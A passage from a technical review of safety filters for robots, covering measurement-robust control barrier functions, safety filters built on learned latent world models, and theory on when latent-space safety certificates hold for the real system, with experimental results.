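A single Lipschitz constant can be very conservative. Suppose the car's speed reading may also be wrong by 1 m/s. At a reading of 20 m/s, the true speed could be as high as 21 m/s, so a distance reading of 32.6 m is enough. A constant that must hold at all speeds up to 30 m/s requires a distance reading of 44.8 m. Agrawal and Panagou's other method looks for one control that satisfies the barrier condition at every state in the observer's error set, which need not be a ball. In their simulations, neither method was always less conservative than the other.

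### What these methods cannot see

The proof by Dean and colleagues assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely, although the controller knows only approximately how the two are related. This allows for inaccurate measurements but excludes the fork, where both states look the same. Agrawal and Panagou object that many real measurements do not determine the state uniquely. Their observers can recover some hidden quantities from a series of measurements, such as speed from successive positions.

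To compute the control efficiently, however, the second method assumes that each command pushes h in the same direction for every state in the error set. At the fork, steering left increases safety in one state and reduces it in the other, so the assumption fails. Better optimisation would not help, because no safe control exists until the controller learns more.

Dean and colleagues calculate how large ε can be before their condition becomes impossible to satisfy, but they assume that commands can be arbitrarily strong, and real hardware has limits. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combines the margin with a backup controller that can return the system to a small, known safe set within a fixed time, as in Goodall and Belardinelli's shield.

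They tested the method on a Segway that had to stay behind a line 2 m away while its task controller drove it forward at 1 m/s. A camera estimated its position, and they set ε to 0.4 m. With an ordinary filter, the real Segway crossed the line even though its estimated position stayed behind it. Adding the margin kept both behind the line. In Agrawal and Panagou's test with a small quadrotor and a physical barrier, an ordinary filter slowed the quadrotor but still let it crash, while their second method kept it clear.

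### Where the error bound comes from

These experiments show that the margin helps, but their error bounds were less certain than the theorems require. Cosner and colleagues chose an error bound of 0.4 m after comparing the camera's estimates with motion-capture measurements. Agrawal and Panagou used their observer's 99.8% confidence region for the true state, although their theorem requires a region that always contains it.

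Dean and colleagues tested a learned estimator in simulation. They trained a regression on 800 labelled camera images to estimate a Segway's position and tilt, and set the error bound ε to 0.2. The Segway stayed in the safe set with the robust filter but left it with the ordinary one. However, the estimation error in the robust run reached 0.201, so the theorem did not strictly apply. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the steepest slopes between grid points, which can understate the true values.

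For some kinds of regression, they can bound the error at every state by

Lγ + σ/√N,

where N is the number of training examples within a distance γ of that state, σ reflects the noise in the labels and L is a smoothness constant. Halving the second term takes four times as many examples near every state.

The more recent *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) still assumes a known bound on the error in each state variable, and suggests taking it from the estimator's known properties or from verification tools. The bound is harder to establish for a trained encoder, because the encoder may discard a difference that the camera recorded.

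## How are safety filters built on learned world models, and how well do they work?

These filters do the safety computation inside a learned world model. People label images that show a failure, and a network is trained on them to recognise failure in the model's latent state. Reinforcement learning is then used to compute, from the model's predictions alone, which states lead to failure and how to avoid them. In tests these filters prevented many failures, and in one experiment all of them, but there is no proof that they will keep a real robot safe.

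### From recordings to a filter

Some failures are easy to see but hard to write as equations. Nobody has a formula for when sweets will fall out of an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for such cases in four steps:

1. Train a world model on recordings of images and actions. Its encoder combines each new image with the model's own prediction to give a latent state z. A transition model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action a.
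2. Label the images and train a failure classifier ℓ(z), which should be positive for safe images and negative for failures. The training loss averages max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) over the safe images and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) over the failures, where the small margin δ stops the network from answering zero everywhere.
3. Use ℓ as the margin to failure, and learn the safety value function and a fallback policy in imagined rollouts, which are sequences of states predicted by the world model.
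4. At runtime, predict the next latent state under the proposed action. If its value is above a threshold ε, allow the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy acts.

In the simulations, the world model is recurrent, so its latent state summarizes earlier images and can include speed. Each imagined rollout starts from a real image, because an arbitrary latent state might not correspond to any real scene. In the first experiment below, the rollouts stop after 25 steps, before the predictions drift too far from the data.

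Step 3 uses the discounted safety Bellman equation with one change:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }.

E is the average over the possible next states under the world model, whereas the robust computations for known bounds use the worst case. If an action leads to a value of +1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, the average is +0.8, so the action counts as safe under V despite a 10% chance of disaster. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several sampled predictions as a more cautious alternative.

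### A comparison with the exact answer

The first test used a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 m/s and steers around an obstacle. The car has only three state variables, so its true safe set can be computed on a grid. The world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving, each with camera images and the car's heading. For comparison, a second filter was trained with the same reinforcement-learning method but had access to the true state and dynamics.

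| | Filter that knows the state | Filter that sees images |
|---|---|---|
| Safe states classed as unsafe | 0.8% of all states | 2.1% |
| Doomed states classed as safe | 1.1% of all states | 0.3% |
| Crashes from 250 states where a crash is avoidable | 4 | 10 |

The image-based filter was more cautious and made fewer dangerous classification errors, but its fallback policy was worse. The fallback policy crashed when started from 4% of the states that the exact controller can handle.

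The recordings determine what the filter can learn. When they contained no right turns, the value function classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. That error makes the filter too cautious, but a hazard missing from the recordings makes it not cautious enough. The filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the recordings have to include some failures.

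### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

In the second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the value function flagged danger at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier flagged it only at step 28, when they had fallen.

Over 50 runs, the task controller alone knocked a block over 36% of the time. Adding the filter reduced that rate to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. With an alternative filter that estimates the probability of failure, the arm knocked a block over in 22% of runs at the stricter setting and completed the task in only 8%.

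Nakamura and colleagues then tested the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles sweets. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random movements, 150 showed careful lifts and 150 showed spills. To produce a task controller that would tend to spill the sweets, they trained it on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing fell out.

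With the bag unsealed, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one Skittle fell out. The improvement is large, but with only 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate with the filter is about 8% to 55%. The filter also did not interfere with a well-trained controller, which lost one Skittle in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it.

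The same filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the transition model had not learned how a stiffer bag moves.

### Why the tests are not a proof

Nakamura and colleagues say that their implementation lacks formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. How errors in one part affect the others is an open question. Even an exact solution of the equation would describe only the world model and would keep the optimistic bias of discounting.

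The thresholds of 0.4 in the block simulation and 0.3 on the real arm leave some room for error. They are tuned settings, because nobody has proven a bound on the value function's error for a latent state of 544 numbers (in the simulations) or about 98,000 (on the real arm).

Two later papers address parts of this problem. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) trains a latent world model for planning and reachability-based verification, aiming for a probabilistic safety guarantee. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adapts the safety analysis to a world model whose predictions are wrong.

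### Why the value function makes a poor barrier function

A switching filter often prevents the failure by stopping the task, whereas a barrier filter would only adjust the proposed action. For a system that moves in steps, the barrier condition is

V(next state) ≥ αV(current state),

with α between 0 and 1. An exact safety value function satisfies it throughout the viability kernel. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found two reasons why the learned ones work badly.

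The first is the classifier, which indicates whether a failure has happened but not how close one is. Suppose the car approaches a wall at 20 m/s and needs 25 m to stop, and the classifier gives +1 in front of the wall and −1 beyond it. Without a discount, V is +1 wherever the car can still stop, whether the wall is 100 m away or 25 m. Every action satisfies the condition until one would make the crash unavoidable, so the barrier filter intervenes as late and as abruptly as a switching filter. If V were the distance left to the wall after an emergency stop, it would fall from 75 m to zero between those two points, and the filter could start to brake early.

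Nakamura and colleagues prove a bound on how steep V can be:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }.

L_V, L_ℓ and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the value function, the margin function and the dynamics. The theorem therefore guarantees a smooth value function if the margin is smooth and γL_f is below 1. The condition on γL_f is restrictive because, at γ = 0.99, the same action may increase the distance between two nearby states by at most about 1% per step. The result is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that a steep margin makes the value function steep, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

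The second reason is that reinforcement learning trains the value estimates mostly on actions the safety policy takes, and that policy may never grasp the bag. A barrier filter has to compare actions near the task controller's proposal, such as dragging or lifting the bag, and the estimates are worst for these actions.

### A smoother margin and mixed data

Nakamura and colleagues smooth the margin by adding a gradient penalty to the classifier's training. They pick points on straight lines between safe and failed latent states and penalise the network when its slope at those points differs from a chosen value. The penalty needs no labels beyond safe and failed. To address the second problem, they draw half of the training rollouts from the task controller and half from the safety policy.

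The filter then generates thousands of candidate actions, keeps those that satisfy the barrier condition and picks the one most similar to the proposed action. If none satisfies it, the fallback policy acts. Checking 7,600 candidates takes about 10 milliseconds, because a network Q(z, a) estimates the value of each action directly. Running the world model for each candidate instead exhausted the graphics card's memory at 50 candidates.

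In a simulation with two obstacles, the task controller alone avoided a collision in 41 of 100 runs. With the smooth margin, both the switching filter and the barrier filter avoided every collision. The barrier filter's corrections were on average 45% smaller than the switching filter's with the smooth margin, but only 13% smaller with the ordinary classifier.

The hardware test again used the bag of Skittles. The table gives averages over 60 runs per filter, 20 from each of three starting positions.

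| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but only the smooth margin let the robot finish the task more often. The remaining stalls all came from one starting position, where the filter sometimes pushed the robot into situations unfamiliar to the task controller. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe movement, a barrier filter trained without the mixed data acted erratically and allowed spills in 20% of runs.

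Zero spills in 60 runs is still compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. The smoothness theorem doesn't change this, because it assumes a known state and an exact value function. Nakamura and colleagues state that a formal guarantee isn't possible because the latent states, dynamics and values are learned.

### Dangers the camera does not show

All these filters assume that the latent state contains the information that matters for safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies two ways in which this assumption fails. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether a failure is happening. In a prediction gap, they reveal a failure once it has happened but give too little warning.

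In an experiment designed to create an estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72°C, but an ordinary camera can't measure temperature. One filter was trained with that camera alone and another with a thermal camera as well. Each filter was tested 20 times. The one with the thermal camera always lifted the pan in time, while the other failed to lift it in 17 trials.

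Kim and colleagues measure such a gap by the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y,

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They estimate the second term by training a linear classifier on the encoder's output and measuring its prediction loss. Apart from sampling error, this loss can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so subtracting it from H(Y) gives a lower bound on the information. Dividing that bound by H(Y) gives a score between 0 and 1.

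On the wax task, the score was 0.22 with the ordinary camera and 0.80 with the thermal camera. Much of this difference doesn't show up in plain accuracy. The classifier for the ordinary camera was right 87% of the time, but only 63% when safe and unsafe cases counted equally. A low score suggests that the latent state lacks the information needed to tell safe cases from unsafe ones, but doesn't prove it, since the information might be present in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

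### Training with an extra sensor

A robot may not need a thermal camera after training. Kim and colleagues trained a third model that receives only ordinary images but has to reconstruct the thermal ones too during training. With a safety filter built on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The extra training could not add information to the ordinary images, and the mutual-information score stayed low, at 0.15. But the world model became better at predicting which actions lead to overheating. The filter trained on ordinary images alone often intervened before the wax overheated, but its fallback policy then left the pan on the hotplate. The third filter's policy had learned to lift the pan. Without a temperature reading, this filter still couldn't detect when it needed to act, so it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with the thermal camera.

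### Full and empty bottles

To test a prediction gap, Kim and colleagues had the robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and counted more than five spilled grains as a failure. The camera scored 0.96 on the mutual-information measure because spilled rice is easy to see, so this measure can't detect a prediction gap. They therefore also had the world models predict 16 steps ahead and checked the predicted labels. A model with a touch sensor in the gripper was barely more accurate overall than one with the camera alone, but when the two disagreed, the touch model was right 75% of the time.

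In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for over half of the action sequences that caused one. The model with touch made this mistake once.

The bottle's hidden contents play the same role as the fallen tree at the fork. If full and empty bottles look the same, a filter has to treat both as full. Kim and colleagues enforced this caution with conformal prediction, using 50 recorded spills to set a threshold on the predicted failure probability and aiming to accept at most about 12% of spills. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the camera-only model, so the camera-only filter blocks almost any action predicted to be slightly risky.

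| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle: filter allowed a spill | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: filter allowed the harmless pour | 18% | 60% |

Calibration made both filters about equally safe, but the camera-only filter blocked 82% of the harmless pours. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a measure of how overcautious a filter must be in a given latent state.

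The 12% target is a mathematical bound on an average over calibration sets and new cases, and it holds only if new spills are exchangeable with the 50 recorded ones. Those all came from the same task controller, so the guarantee may not hold with a different one.

### Pre-trained vision models

The encoder on the real arm was DINOv2, a vision model that other researchers had trained on a large, general collection of images. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared five pre-trained encoders in simulation. They either kept each encoder fixed or fine-tuned it by updating its weights while the safety value function was learning.

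Fine-tuning usually reduced failures. With a compact version of DINOv2's output, it cut the average number of failure states per run on a driving task from 4.96 to 0.60, compared with 8.18 without a filter. Some filters with fixed encoders did worse than no filter. Fine-tuning also made some filters too cautious. On a harder driving task, the fine-tuned DINOv2 filter halved the number of failure states, but the car reached its goal in only 26% of runs instead of all of them. Fine-tuning also changes the latent states on which the world model was trained, so the model's predictions no longer match them, and the filter must rely on Q(z, a) alone to evaluate actions.

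An encoder that recognises failures well doesn't necessarily make a good filter. The full DINOv2 output, with about 75,000 numbers, gave one of the best failure classifiers on three tasks but never produced the filter with the fewest failures. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that its size makes the value function harder to learn.

### Changing the failure set at runtime

A new failure set normally requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the user specify the failure with an image, for example of objects lying where they shouldn't. A small network maps latent states to a representation where similar failures are close together, and every state similar enough to the user's image counts as a failure. The value function takes the encoded image as an extra input. During training, random images from the recordings replace the user's image.

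In a car simulation, AnySafe's fallback policy avoided failure from 92% of the starting states where that was possible, compared with 91% for a filter trained on a single fixed failure set. But AnySafe classed 8% of the states where failure was unavoidable as safe, twice the fixed filter's rate. On a real robot arm that swept objects across a table, the objects came closer to the forbidden region than allowed in under 2% of cases.

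AnySafe sets its similarity threshold by conformal prediction, which guarantees that it recognises a chosen share of failures. The filter then applies that threshold to the value function, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the value function's errors are small and that the user's image was in the world model's training data.

*CrossSafe* varies the robot instead of the failure set. In simulation, a filter trained on four two-armed robots reduced collisions on a fifth it had not been trained on.

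Setting constraints in language would be more convenient, but so far it works less well. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter to follow instructions such as "avoid the milk box" (*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*). On a simulated grasping task, it reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. On a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%. The filter did respond to the instruction, since in a separate grasping test the robot touched the named object in 26% of runs and an unnamed one in 74%. With objects new to the filter, collisions with the named object rose to 52%.

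A version that received the exact positions of all objects also collided in 46% of the grasping runs, so better vision alone would not solve this problem. Much of the difficulty lies in learning the value function.

Training such a filter also requires labels showing which states violate the instruction. In these experiments, the simulator produced the labels from measured distances. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could label the states instead. They showed each of 11 models 250 images with a violation and 250 without. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe images but only 56% of the violations. A filter trained on its labels would therefore learn to treat many violations as safe.

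## When does a certificate on a learned representation hold for the real system?

A certificate computed from latent states holds for the real system if the latent model's error is small enough and real states that share a latent state differ little enough in safety. Engineers can add a margin for each source of error, but only model error can be detected from the latent states. If the difference in safety is unbounded, no certificate exists for that encoder, and a monitor that reads only latent states and actions may be unable to detect the danger.

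### A margin for model error

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, derived the margin for model error. In their setting, an encoder E maps the real state x to a latent state z = E(x), a controller chooses its action from z, and an engineer has found a barrier function φ for the latent model. Let γ be the largest gap between the predicted and true rates of change of z over all real states in the region of interest, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of φ.

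In the latent model, φ falls no faster than αφ. In the real system, the model error can speed up the fall by at most Lγ:

dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ.

When φ reaches −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so φ cannot fall further. A real system that starts with φ(E(x)) ≥ −Lγ/α therefore keeps φ(E(x)) at or above that value, and the certificate holds for the real system with a margin of Lγ/α. A larger α shrinks the margin but lets the system approach the edge of the set faster.

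In one example, two vehicles with six state variables in total must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The encoder keeps only their relative position and the heading of the controlled vehicle. A disturbance missing from the model can push that vehicle at up to 1 unit per second. With L = 1, γ = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the filter uses a minimum distance of 5 units. In simulation, the vehicles stayed at least 4.5 units apart even though the disturbance always pushed them towards each other.

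Lutkus and colleagues designed that encoder by hand. They also trained one that compresses the four state variables of a cart balancing a pole into two, and applied a similar theorem about stability. In that case, the margin was 3.13, on a scale where the certified region ended at 6.71. They estimated the constants on grids and say they did not rigorously verify the theorem's conditions. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) takes a related approach, using a function that bounds the mismatch between the outputs of two systems.

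### Real states that share a latent state

The theorem's second condition is that no failure state may map to a latent state in the certified set, including the margin. The real states that an encoder maps to the same latent state form a fiber, and a single failure state in a fiber excludes that latent state from the certified set. The two-vehicle system meets this condition. Its encoder drops the vehicles' absolute positions, but safety depends only on the distance between them, so all states in a fiber are equally safe.

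A trained encoder comes with no such assurance. Kim and colleagues point out that this problem differs from ordinary state estimation. In their wax experiment, an engineer writing down the state variables would include temperature and could track the uncertainty about it, but a latent state learned from ordinary images may not represent temperature at all.

### A system that no latent certificate can protect

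Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that a fiber can make certification impossible even if the latent model is perfect. Their system has two state variables. With simple constants, it obeys

dx₁/dt = u, dx₂/dt = x₁ + x₂.

The encoder maps the state x = (x₁, x₂) to z = x₁. The true safety of a state is h(x) = 1 − x₁ − x₂/2, and the system has failed when h(x) is negative. A certificate is a function φ(z) that does not exceed h(x) in any state the system can reach.

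The latent model dz/dt = u is exact, because x₂ has no effect on x₁. Suppose the controller always applies u = 0 and the system starts with x₁ = 0. The latent state then stays at zero forever, and the outcome depends on where x₂ starts:

- If x₂ starts at 0, it stays there, and h is always 1.
- If x₂ starts at 0.1, it grows as 0.1eᵗ, so h = 1 − 0.05eᵗ. The system fails after 3.0 seconds, and after 5 seconds h is −6.4.

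A certificate assigns the same number, φ(0), to both runs. That number would have to be at most h throughout the second run, but h falls without limit there, so no such number exists. The function 1 − z satisfies the barrier condition with γ = 0, but it equals 1 throughout both runs. Every fiber of this system contains a failure state, so the set that the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues could certify is empty, and the example doesn't contradict their theorem.

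### Why no monitor can notice

The two runs produce the same latent states and actions at every moment, so any monitor computed from those histories raises an alarm in both runs or in neither. A longer memory, a larger network or a better-calibrated threshold would make no difference. Checking the model's predictions doesn't help either, because they are exactly right. Telling the runs apart requires an encoder that keeps x₂ or a sensor that measures it.

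Mootz and colleagues show the same failure on a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 m to either side of the centre. Their encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity and drops the cart's position and velocity. Without friction, the dropped variables don't affect the pole's motion, so the latent history contains no information about them. Two runs had identical latent histories. In one, the cart started at rest in the centre and left the track after 9.0 seconds. In the other, it started 1.5 m from the centre, moving outwards at 0.5 m/s, and left the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

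The impossibility proof needs a variable that is hidden, unstable and able to reduce safety without limit. If any of these properties is missing, a certificate may exist:

- If x₂ affects x₁ slightly, so that dx₁/dt = u + cx₂, an observer can recover it as (dz/dt − u)/c. With c = 0.01, however, it multiplies any error in measuring dz/dt by 100.
- If x₂ is stable, it stays within a limited range as long as x₁ does.
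- If the damage levels off, as in h = 1 − x₁ − ½tanh(x₂), x₂ can never cost more than ½. The function ½ − z is then a valid certificate, although x₂ is still hidden and unstable.

### The fiber defect

When the damage has a limit, Mootz and colleagues turn that limit into a second margin. For each latent state z, they pick one reachable state in its fiber as the reference, x_z. The fiber defect is the most by which any other reachable state in the fiber is less safe:

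D(z) = sup over reachable x with E(x) = z of ( h(x_z) − h(x) ).

Suppose an encoder for the car keeps distance and speed but drops whether the road is wet. The car brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one, and h is the distance left ahead of it after an emergency stop. From 20 m/s, the car needs 25 m to stop on the dry road and 40 m on the wet one, so the defect is 15 m with the dry road as the reference. At 10 m/s, the defect is 3.75 m.

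The barrier must also be calibrated, meaning that φ(z) is at most h(x_z) for every reachable latent state. The bound then follows in three steps. The true safety h(x) is at least h(x_z) − D(z) by the definition of the defect. This is at least φ(z) − D(z) by calibration, and φ(z) is at least −Lγ/α by the result of Lutkus and colleagues. With D̄ as the largest defect of any reachable fiber,

h(x) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄).

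The right-hand side is negative or zero, so the bound limits how badly the system can fail but does not rule out failure. To rule it out, the engineer subtracts Lγ/α + D̄ from φ and has the filter enforce this stricter barrier. If the stricter barrier still satisfies the barrier condition, h stays non-negative. The engineer must check this condition again, because the controller may be unable to hold the system at the new boundary.

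A single margin for all fibers can be larger than necessary. If the car can reach 30 m/s, its largest defect is 33.75 m, and a filter that uses D̄ requires this much extra road even at 10 m/s, where a filter that uses D(z) requires only 3.75 m.

### When the hidden part contracts

Mootz and colleagues prove that the defect is finite if the hidden dynamics contract, meaning that the gap between any two hidden states with the same latent state and action shrinks at a rate of at least a. If the hidden part starts within V₀ of zero and the rest of the system pushes it at a rate of at most κ, the hidden part always stays within V₀ + κ/a of zero. A fiber is therefore at most 2(V₀ + κ/a) wide, and the defect is at most this width times the steepest slope of h along the fiber.

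A variant of the two-variable system shows how much the value of a matters. Let dx₂/dt = x₁ − ax₂, with x₁ fixed at 0.5 and x₂ starting anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent barrier 1 − z is then 0.5 in every row of the table.

| Contraction rate a | Upper limit of x₂ | Fiber defect (reference x₂ = 0) | Lower limit of true safety h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
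| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | none | infinite | none |

At a = 0.25 the defect is finite but the system still fails, so an engineer has to compare the defect with the safety margin. The general formula is also loose. At a = 0.8 it bounds the defect at 1.425, more than three times the true value, so a check that used this bound would reject a safe system.

### A test for linear systems

For linear systems, engineers can check whether the defect is finite before they train a controller or a barrier. The dynamics are dx/dt = Ax + Bu, the encoder is z = Cx, and h changes at a constant rate w·d along any direction d. The test has three steps:

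1. Find the directions d that never affect the latent state, now or later. These satisfy Cd = 0, CAd = 0, CA²d = 0 and so on.
2. Among them, find the directions along which a difference between two states grows over time. Two states that differ only in a hidden direction always receive the same action, so A alone determines how the difference evolves.
3. Check whether h changes along any of the growing directions.

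Mootz and colleagues call h safety-detectable through the encoder if it doesn't change along any growing hidden direction. They prove that the defect is then finite, provided that the observed part of the state and the set of starting states are bounded. If h does change along a growing hidden direction, no continuous certificate exists. This half of the theorem assumes that the set of starting states has some spread in every direction around a run that doesn't become safer without limit.

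The two-variable system fails the test because x₂ grows and h depends on it. If h were 1 − x₁, the system would pass, even though x₂ would still grow. Classical detectability would reject the encoder even then, because it requires every hidden direction to shrink, including those that don't affect safety.

The theorem excludes hidden directions that neither grow nor shrink exponentially, because motion along them may or may not stay bounded. A constant hidden offset stays bounded, but a cart moving at a constant hidden velocity drifts without limit. Mootz and colleagues therefore analysed the cart directly instead of relying on the test.

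### Estimating the margins for trained encoders

Mootz and colleagues then trained encoders that compress the cart's four state variables into two. They trained 30 plain encoders to predict the latent dynamics and imitate an expert controller. They trained another 30 to also make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. The cart left the track in a test run with one plain encoder, so they excluded that encoder from the comparison.

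The barrier for each remaining encoder was h = 1 − |position|/2, where position is the cart position read out of the latent state. The estimated bound counted as usable if the barrier's largest value exceeded Lγ/α plus the estimated defect, so that at least some latent states would qualify as safe.

| | Plain encoders | Encoders trained to keep cart position |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in recovered position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
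| Latent-model error γ, lowest to highest | 0.23–2.27 | 0.38–3.49 |
| Estimated fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The defect completely separates the encoders with usable bounds from those without, but the model error doesn't distinguish them and was slightly higher on average for the encoders with usable bounds. A defect of 0.803 corresponds to 1.6 m of track, which is most of the distance from the centre to the edge, while 0.032 corresponds to about 6 cm.

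The number of usable bounds also depends on α. The encoders trained to keep position had 3 usable bounds at α = 1, 19 at α = 2 and 30 at α = 8, while the plain encoders had none at any setting.

All 59 controllers kept the cart on the track, so the difference is in what the theorem could guarantee about them, not in how safely they behaved. The excluded encoder shows why the guarantee matters. In its failed run, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26.

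The estimates are diagnostic, not a proof, because they come from sampled states. Mootz and colleagues say the estimates could overstate or understate the true defect. No example in the paper builds a working filter. The encoders took the true state as input and learned from true states, their rates of change and an expert with full information, none of which an image-based world model has. The theory also assumes a static encoder, which maps each state to a latent state without memory. Whether the results hold for recurrent world models, such as the one Nakamura and colleagues used for their simulated filters, is still unknown.

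### How training can drop unstable directions

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common training method for world models can produce a representation that omits the system's unstable modes. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict the next latent state instead of the next image. An encoder that outputs a constant would make this prediction trivial, so the training loss has a second term that pushes the latent states to spread out like a standard Gaussian distribution.

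Suppose a linear system has a stable part and an unstable part, and the unstable part doesn't affect the stable one. An encoder can keep only the stable part and rescale it. If the stable part follows a Gaussian distribution in the training data, the latent states have exactly the required spread, and a linear model predicts them without error. This minimises both terms of the loss, even though the encoder has dropped every unstable direction. Toso and colleagues also prove that a controller acting on latent states can stabilise a linear system only if every direction that doesn't die out by itself remains detectable.

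One remedy is to train another network to recover the sequence of actions from the first and last latent states. If the recovery is exact and the training actions are varied enough, the encoder must keep every direction in which actions can move the system within that number of steps. Exact recovery requires at least as many latent dimensions as there are action values in the sequence, so in practice the extra loss encourages the encoder to keep these directions but doesn't guarantee it.

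One test of the remedy used images of a cart and pole. A linear feedback controller computed from the standard model never kept the pole balanced in ten trials, while one computed from the improved model always did. But planners that searched over action sequences succeeded in at least nine trials out of ten even with the standard model. That model had therefore kept some information about the unstable motion. The theorem describes what training allows, which may not be what it usually produces. The choice of model made a larger difference to planning for a simulated two-legged walker, which covered 9.15 m on average with the improved model, less than 1 m with the standard ones, and 14.43 m when the planner used the simulator itself.

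### Counting the overlap

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state and a numerical measure of safety. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues replace it with an overlap measure that needs only recorded transitions, labeled by whether the action led to a failure. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

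Suppose a cell contains 50 safe transitions and one unsafe transition. A filter that makes one decision per cell must either accept all 51 or refuse all 51. So if such a filter accepts no unsafe transition in the data, the share of safe transitions it refuses is at least the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly the cells containing an unsafe transition achieves this minimum.

The test task was to push a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. An action counted as unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the push or while braking afterwards. Mootz and colleagues compared three latent states:

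- the planner's latent state, from a world model trained without safety labels;
- a jointly trained one, from a world model that also learned to predict the labels;
- a safety latent state, from a separate encoder trained only on the labels.

They trained the same small classifier on each and used conformal prediction to set its threshold so that each filter would accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

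| | Planner's | Jointly trained | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Accepted share of the unsafe actions caused by the block | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The 2% average can hide errors on actions involving the block, as the third row shows. Most unsafe actions involved a wall, so a filter could meet the target while accepting many unsafe actions that involved the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state gave the same decision for both scenes in every pair, while the filter on the safety latent state decided correctly in both scenes for 86% of pairs.

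The planner's world model had been trained with the action-recovery loss of Toso and colleagues, but it still lost information about the block. Their theorem covers only information about what actions can change, and no push moves the block. Keeping a system controllable and keeping it safe can therefore require different information.

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. The separate safety encoder reduced the collision rate to about 7%. Most of the remaining collisions were with walls. The other two filters avoided walls more often because they stopped the ball so frequently.

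The overlap depends on the size of the cells. Doubling the number of latent cells reduced it to 0.84–0.86 for the planner's latent state and 0.37 for the safety latent state, which still had the lower overlap. The refusal rate also depends on the classifier, so it doesn't isolate what the encoder lost. The same classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the full true state, more than with the safety latent state. The study covers one maze and one world model, and the conformal guarantee applies to random actions like those in the recordings, not to the actions a planner chooses.

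### Checking a set of states instead of a point

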